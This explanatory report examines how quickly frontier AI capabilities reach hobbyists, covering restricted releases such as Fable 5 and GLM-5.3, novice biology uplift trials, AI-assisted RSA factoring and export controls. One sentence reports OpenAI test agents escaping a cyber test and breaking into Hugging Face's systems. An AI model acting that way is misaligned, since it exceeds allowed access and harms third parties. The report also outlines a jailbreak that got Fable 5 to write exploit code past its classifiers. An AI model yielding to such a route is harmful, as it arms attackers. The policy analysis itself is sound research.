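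According to Meta's paper, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it was less than a tenth of the size. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a free program that used 4-bit quantization to run LLaMA on a MacBook. Quantization reduced the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the smaller model on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware.

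Two days after llama.cpp came out, Artem Andreenko had the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 4 GB of memory. A day later, Anish Thite had it running on a phone. These were demonstrations more than useful tools. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token and the phone took 26, so a 100-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone.

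GPT-3's diffusion lag therefore depends heavily on the level of access. Hobbyists could use it as a hosted service without a waiting list after 18 months, download a model of the same size after 26, and run something comparable on a laptop after a little over 33. The leak affected only the last of these. Laptop use depended mainly on quantization and a small, well-trained model, but without the leak Gerganov's program would have had little to run.

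Meta could not get the files back. In July 2023 it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it for most commercial purposes.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was concerned about how well the model could find and exploit software flaws (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It was still withholding the model from general release in mid-November, according to Ding and Anderson (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

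OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and AISI counted both models among the largest advances in cyber ability it had recorded. GPT-5.5 had filters against misuse, but the public could buy access to it. Holding back Mythos Preview therefore probably delayed outsiders' access to similar abilities less than it would have if no other company had been close to matching it.

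On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and answer for signs of hacking. When they detect any, they block the answer and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

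The classifiers can make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then usually reaches only harmless material. But ordinary programmers sometimes get an answer from the older model even though their requests are harmless.

Hobbyists got most of what a Mythos-class model can do about two months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, but not the ability that had led Anthropic to hold it back. Anthropic says Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, whereas Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

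### The directive of June 12

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government directed that access to it be suspended. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

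Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Friday 12 June officials tried for hours and failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

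The Commerce Department's letter required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic's own foreign employees needed one too. The letter did not ban the models outright, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The encryption rules of the 1990s, by contrast, let Americans use the strong version of a product.

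Anthropic complied but objected that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. In Anthropic's later, wider tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order did not stop anyone from getting the behaviour that had alarmed the government.

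Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government never published its evidence. Officials may also have feared that the same trick would work for more harmful purposes. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected someone eventually would.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and some American organisations regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Ordinary users had been without Fable 5 for nearly 19 days, although they could still use Anthropic's older models.

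In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding. It promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to give government researchers computing time.

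With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find or learn it

The first criterion depends on how widely capabilities have spread. If a freely downloadable model can already do what a jailbreak unlocks, the jailbreak adds little, so the same flaw in a closed model becomes less serious as open-weight models improve.

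When Fable 5 returned, hobbyists with a subscription could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July. After that, they had to buy extra credits to use it.

### Government approval for GPT-5.6

Soon after the June directive, OpenAI gave the government a veto over each customer for GPT-5.6, then its newest model, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes this as a request to limit the model to vetted partners. The request affected hobbyists much as an order would have, since a private person had little chance of becoming a vetted partner.

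The restriction does not seem to have lasted long in this form. By August the Chinese company Z.ai was using a version called GPT-5.6 Luna to grade answers in its own tests, so access had evidently become much wider.

Four days after Fable 5 went offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. It was weaker than Fable 5, but no government could switch it off. Dawn reports that the restrictions made some companies more interested in open-weight models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments considered Mythos-level models risky, China would not want them to be open either.

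### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Ding and Anderson add that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights later that month.

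Accounts differ on how the model became so capable. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. On its page for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Both could be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it became better at exploiting them than planned. Z.ai also says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later stages of training. Anyone with enough money and skill could therefore have tried similar training on the GLM-5.2 weights, which had been public since June.

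OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August that open-weight models with nearly the best cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI's own test agents had recently escaped from a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It also suggests the alarm about open-weight models may be greater than the threat justifies.

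By early September, the GLM-5.3 page listed 37 quantized versions and 410,074 downloads in a month. Many of those downloads were probably automatic, and few of the people who downloaded the model could run it at home. At 4 bits per weight, its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB, which fits on a rented machine with eight H100 chips but not on any gaming card.

### China's draft export controls

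The Chinese government had been discussing limits of its own since the summer. In July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautions that the report relied on three unnamed sources and that the limits might apply only to future models. Alibaba had already stopped publishing the weights of its best model by April, apparently for business reasons.

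On 16 October the Commerce and Science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The six include AI that writes and disguises malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or government systems. The 17 include AI that finds software vulnerabilities above a certain level of skill.

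The rule that matters most to hobbyists covers the weights and source code of large models. A company would need a licence to export them if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the top ten in the world on some measure

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares each condition with existing models. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had reached about a fifth of that. The US government used the same number in a 2023 order on AI, and a California law now uses it too.

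The training threshold is hard for current Chinese designs to reach because most of them are mixtures of experts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold only after

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or 160 trillion tokens. But because the second condition counts all of a model's parameters, whether active or not, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion put it well over the limit. ChinaTalk found four earlier Chinese models above two trillion, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. More will follow, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A company could also stay under the limit on purpose by building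 a model with 1.9 trillion.

Neither threshold would have covered GLM-5.3, whose own developer thought it needed a delay. It has well under half of the required two trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached the training threshold. It would need a licence only under the top-ten condition or the separate rule on finding vulnerabilities. The top-ten condition is vague because the draft mentions performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety and training efficiency, but not whose rankings count.

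The draft is also much less strict about open-weight models than the thresholds suggest. It exempts anything already in the public domain through open publication or academic papers. The Commerce Ministry says that companies openly publishing new restricted technology would get an automatic licence and could export as soon as they registered (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). According to a summary by the American law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), access through apps and hosted services would need no licence, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted by Shivam, thinks it remains unclear how the fast procedure for open models would work in practice.

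One part of the announcement, a requirement that companies register before they export any of the listed technologies, took effect immediately. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed both the registration and the procedures for publishing models openly, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

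ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption for published technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. On 4 November, during the consultation, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing fits ChinaTalk's argument, but Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and there is no evidence that the draft rules affected its plans.

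The rules were still a draft after the consultation closed on 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that the list of controlled technologies and the kinds of export that companies must register remained unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still calls the proposal a consultation draft, although the firm seems to have written parts of it before the consultation closed.

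The developers acted before the final version appeared. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. It still published the weights of the small Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, so for now people with one graphics card have lost less than people who rent large machines.

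### The cases compared

The table gives the earliest date on which anyone could freely download a model about as good as the one held back.

| Model | Who restricted it, and why | What ended the restriction | Free equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenAI, fear of fake news and spam | OpenAI published it after nearly nine months | A copy by two Brown graduates, after six months |
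| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OpenAI, income and control of misuse | Waiting list ended after 18 months; weights never published | BLOOM, after nearly 26 months |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Meta, to prevent misuse | Leak, after about a week | The leaked weights themselves |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic, hacking ability | Not ended by mid-November | None with similar hacking ability, as far as tests show |
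| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | US government, a way around its safeguards | Negotiation and a new classifier, after nearly 19 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro on one general index, after five months |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | US government, national security | Access wider by August | GLM-5.3 on a few tests, in August |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Z.ai, hacking ability | Z.ai published it after about two weeks | The model itself |

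Seven cases are too few to give an average lag, and the lags measure different things. The wait depended mainly on the cost of training a copy for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and on negotiations between a company and a government for Fable 5. The cases also don't establish that diffusion is getting faster. The lag was 26 months for GPT-3 and five for Fable 5, but it was only six for GPT-2 in 2019, when far fewer organisations were training such models.

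The table also leaves out any dangerous model that a company has trained and kept secret, so it probably includes too large a share of short or unsuccessful restrictions. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without a delay, so OpenAI's finding that few people had misused GPT-2 is weak evidence of whether holding it back was necessary.

Narrower conclusions are safer. A developer that sends copies of a model's weights to many people can lose control of them within days, as happened with LLaMA. A company can keep its weights private for years without stopping others from training an equivalent model, as happened with GPT-3. Governments can withdraw a hosted model in a single evening and restore it later, but they can't do this with a model that people have downloaded.

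### Whether anyone can download an equivalent to Mythos Preview

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability. Hobbyists can probably get a model with comparable general ability. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than Mythos Preview, on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. But general indexes tend to overstate the ability of open-weight models, and they don't measure hacking ability specifically.

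GLM-5.3 is the strongest candidate. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, according to Z.ai, its developer. That is slightly ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much weaker at exploiting flaws. With six hours per task in ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks, while the two best closed models in Z.ai's comparison solved 247 and 293. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 and 76.5 for the two best closed models. These closed models are newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison is not exact.

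Epoch AI's estimate is a little less conclusive. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tests. Counting back from the model's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from October gives March or April, about when it appeared. Together with the exploitation scores, this suggests that no downloadable model could match Mythos Preview at hacking as of early December.

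Hobbyists have now waited eight months, longer than the four to seven months AISI measured for earlier cyber abilities. The wait may grow if Chinese developers keep removing cyber abilities from the models they publish. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material on attacks out of the training data makes misuse harder but does not eliminate the risk. Once the weights are public, other people can try to train the missing skills back in, and Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without training a new base model.

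## Trials and usage data on what individuals do with access

A diffusion lag shows when hobbyists can first use a model of a certain ability. It does not show that they can do everything the model's test scores suggest, because most benchmarks test a model alone, on expert-written questions. The best evidence on beginners comes from biology, where researchers gave them access to AI models and a real laboratory.

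### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, a statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models' misuse filters were off.

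The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result depended on three of them: keeping human cells alive in a dish, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

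Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100, just above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

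So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

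Most experts had expected a larger effect. Before they knew the results, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, these forecasters would associate that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak.

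These beginners had some advantages a hobbyist would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and models without filters. However, participants could use AI only during sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors suggests that such trials may underestimate what AI can do for people outside them, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. But the participants who used AI most did no better at the cell task than the others, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

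### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, a model with better answers would not help beginners much.

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before doing any hands-on work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 then succeeded. This suggested that most of them had failed during the hands-on work.

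But many had asked for several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used an incorrect combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). The models had often given incorrect advice.

If all 60 participants had made the right choices and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Doubling the number who finished cloning would not necessarily have doubled the main result, because participants also had to grow cells and produce a virus.

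Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and warn against treating inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this warning some support, since more than half of the people without AI kept cells alive, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find hard because it is usually taught in person.

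But newer models still make serious mistakes in planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested models on complete cloning plans for a given scientific aim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6 percent, but failed 14 of the 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. Models often proposed steps that did not work together. Beginners depend on the model most and are the least likely to notice this, though an experienced biologist might.

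Another trial is needed to find out whether the better advice available in 2026 lets beginners do the work. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, because four new frontier models came out during the first one. It acknowledges that this schedule works only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which they can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

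Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Later that month Alibaba released the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which fits on one gaming graphics card and matches Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the trial, on the ECI. Hobbyists could therefore run a model of similar general ability at home within days of the first good evidence about what such models do for beginners.

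### Beginners at a screen

Models helped beginners far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their models, which included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models can't explain the difference between the two studies.

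The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the beginners knew more or could do an expert's job. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, and the study wasn't fully randomised. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience usually did one long task each.

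Models working alone often did better than people who used them. On a test of practical virology, experts averaged 22 percent, beginners with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of the gap between beginners with AI and the latest models may come from the newer models' greater ability, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with the models their participants used. Beginners sometimes did not ask for what the model could give them or did not make the best use of its answer.

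There is less evidence from other fields. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a newcomer to hacking contests who used an AI agent. The agent provided an overview and a strategy early on, but this is a single case, and the newcomer was already a skilled IT professional.

In a study of premature birth, a graduate student and a high-school student used AI to write programs that predicted a baby's gestational age from medical data. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* reports that the results matched those of expert teams who had analysed the same data, and in one case beat them. The two students worked with established scientists, so they were not strictly hobbyists. They could also reliably check the programs, because the data included the correct answers. The beginners in the laboratory, by contrast, had to assemble,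 grow and sequence their DNA before they could learn that a model had given them the wrong fragment.

### Factoring records with AI agents

Factoring large numbers is another task in which anyone can check the answer. RSA encryption, invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The table shows the last three records.

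| Number | Size | Date | Who factored it | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | An international team | 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | Eric Lu of Cognition, with the company's Devin agents | About 13 years on one GPU |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | Stephen Weis of Anthropic, with Claude | About 30 years on one GPU |

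The 2020 team used university and national computing clusters in France, Germany and the United States, along with free software that some of its members had helped develop (*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020)). Lu started from the same software, which uses the number field sieve. This method collects billions of numerical relations, then solves a very large system of equations to combine them into the two factors. Lu's agents helped rewrite the slow parts for graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the runs.

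Lu says the factorization of RSA-260 did not use a new mathematical attack. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the project cut the cost of collecting relations, the step that took over three quarters of the computing time, to about a tenth of the previous public best. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume for hardware, a tenfold saving equals almost seven years of hardware progress.

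Agents helped one person with a job that had previously needed a team, but the job still required a lot of computing power. Lu estimated the equivalent cost at $414,000. Weis's calculation used about 30 GPU-years in ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. At the GPU price Lu used, it would have cost over $900,000. Weis ran it on idle machines, according to Ivezic (2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*), but few people have that many idle GPUs.

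Both men worked for AI companies and used far more computing than a private person could afford, so neither was strictly a hobbyist. For a hobbyist to factor RSA-260 with $5,000, the cost would have to fall 83-fold. Cheaper hardware alone would take about 13 years to achieve that. If better software also cut the cost tenfold, it would take a little over six years.

The records also do not threaten most encryption in use today. Modern RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits, and factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, according to the standard formula for the number field sieve's running time.

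Hobbyists factor much smaller numbers than RSA-896, which has 270 digits. The undated post *quadratic sieve* describes how its author used OpenAI's Codex agent to write a factoring program for an Nvidia RTX 3050, a cheap gaming card, to find the largest number it could factor in about a minute. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski report factoring the 120-digit RSA-120 on consumer hardware, and numbers of 130 and 140 digits on clusters of data-centre chips. The sieve they used is slower for large numbers than the number field sieve, so a home computer running the latter can probably factor numbers somewhat longer than 120 digits.

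In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks at a price some hobbyists could afford. Epoch AI's researchers are specialists, however, so the test does not show how well a beginner would do with the same model.

### How many people use which models

User counts show how far AI has spread but not what people achieve with it. Each available figure also leaves out a large group.

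| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 400 million a week in 2025 | People using one hosted service, at home or at work | Users of other services and of local models |
| OpenRouter traffic | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 33 percent in June 2026 | Requests through one service that passes them to many models | Chat apps, direct sales by developers and local models |
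| GLM-5.3 downloads | 410,074 in a month | Downloads from one page, many of them probably automatic | Copies from elsewhere, and whether anyone ran the model |

The ChatGPT figure is old and now too low as a measure of how many people use hosted AI. It also does not separate hobbyists from employees.

People who run models at home are much harder to count, because a saved model can run without connecting to a server. Download figures are a poor substitute, since one person may download a dozen versions of a model in an evening and another may use a single file for a year. Local users are probably a small minority, because a suitable machine costs well over a thousand dollars, while a subscription to a better hosted model costs $20 a month.

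Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January 2026 to 33 percent in June, and that DeepSeek took a clear lead. The US government restricted Fable 5 only in June, so the restriction probably doesn't explain most of the fall, and the price of closed models is a more likely reason.

The other 67 percent includes traffic to closed models from other companies, so it is not the open-weight share. Traffic is also a poor guide to the number of people, since one company's automated agents can send more requests than thousands of hobbyists. And someone who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter is still running it on another company's computers. The figures therefore suggest that OpenRouter's customers are moving towards open-weight models, but not that more people are running them at home.

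### Whether AI reached ordinary people first

In *Power to the people* (2025), Andrej Karpathy argued that language models had reversed the usual order in which technology spreads. Electricity, computers and GPS reached governments or armies first, then companies, and individuals last. He claimed that language models have instead benefited ordinary people most, while companies and governments lag behind.

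Karpathy gives three reasons why language models help individuals more than companies. A model's answers are slightly below expert level on almost every subject, which helps a person with one speciality more than a company that already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts. Companies also have to fit a model into old computer systems, security rules and legal duties, where one invented answer can be expensive. And large organisations are slow to change.

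The claim fits the timing of hosted access well, because people at home can often use a new frontier model on the day it comes out. It is less clear that individuals have benefited more than companies. Karpathy's main evidence for this is that ChatGPT has 400 million weekly users, but that number doesn't measure how much they gain from it, and many of them use it at work.

The trials only partly support Karpathy's first reason. In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners could answer questions that had been far beyond them, but beginners in the laboratory trial gained little or nothing on the core tasks. A company's experts may gain less new ability from a model than beginners do, but they are more likely to notice when it is wrong.

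Karpathy also expected the situation to change if money could buy a much better model. In 2025, he wrote, Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else. The differences have grown since then, as companies charge individuals more for larger plans and their best models, and developers can get better answers from many models by paying for more reasoning. But a hobbyist can still afford some use of the best public models, so the gap between a hobbyist and a rich company is much smaller in hosted access than in hardware.

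The ability to run a model's weights on one's own machine still spreads in the same order as computers did. Laboratories have it first, then companies with data-centre hardware, and most hobbyists last.

Karpathy's claim fits unreleased models worst. Selected organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview for months while the public did not. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency and many large technology companies urged everyone to move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes these warnings to unpublished discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the cryptography papers Anthropic had released on 30 November. The post's author knows of nobody who has broken the encryption now in use. The two companies had the results before anyone else, and the public first heard of them through the warnings.

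## The arguments over containment and the use of the delay

If OpenAI and Anthropic have found a way to weaken today's encryption, everyone who relies on it needs to switch to stronger encryption before someone else finds it too. In debates over how to govern powerful AI models, people disagree about whether such delays are long enough to be useful and whether governments can or should lengthen them.

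### When a delay is long enough

Let L be the lag between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and the day hobbyists can use it. Let A be the time defenders wait before they get access themselves, and N the time they then need to act. Defenders are ready in time only if

L > A + N

The preparation window is the lag (L) minus the time a defender waits for access (A). AISI puts the lag for cyber abilities at four to seven months, so a company with access from the first day has that long to fix its systems, and one that waits two months for access has two to five months.

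Fixing software flaws has taken much longer than that. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so only about 4 percent were fixed. If maintainers fixed those 217 in the seven months after Project Glasswing began, they averaged 31 a month, and at that rate the rest would take about 13 years.

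This calculation is probably too gloomy. Many of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 exploited flaws in Firefox whose fixes had not yet reached users, for only about $1,000 per attack. N might be a few days for a browser that updates itself and many years for a neglected server, so some defenders can be ready while others are not.

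L is also uncertain. Hobbyists have already waited eight months for a model that matches Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but a state agency that steals or copies a model may wait much less.

In biology, N could be far longer than any lag measured so far. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He expects defences to take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A lag of six months would be useless unless it gave governments time to stop the model's release. However, L should run until a beginner can do the laboratory work, not just until a model can answer experts' questions. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that beginners' ability to do the work comes later.

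### Control at the source

One way to lengthen L is to control the few organisations that can train a frontier model. Closed developers can guard their weights against theft, and governments can restrict the supply of chips or require a licence to publish weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

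FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how as chokepoints. It argues that well-designed controls would slow China's training of frontier models and give the United States time to use its own. It is concerned with the Chinese military, but most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers would also delay hobbyists' access.

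The United States has moved away from controlling weights. In January 2025 it created an export category for some closed models' weights, but four months later it said it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the category in November 2026, in the same rule that tightened chip controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new rule closes a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips were renting them in other countries. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of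 bits in each number it handles. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The law firm Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is

12,000,000 × 50,000 / 790,000,000 ≈ 760 chips

This many H100s would cost $19 million to $27 million. A hobbyist who rents a machine with eight of them uses about one hundredth of the threshold.

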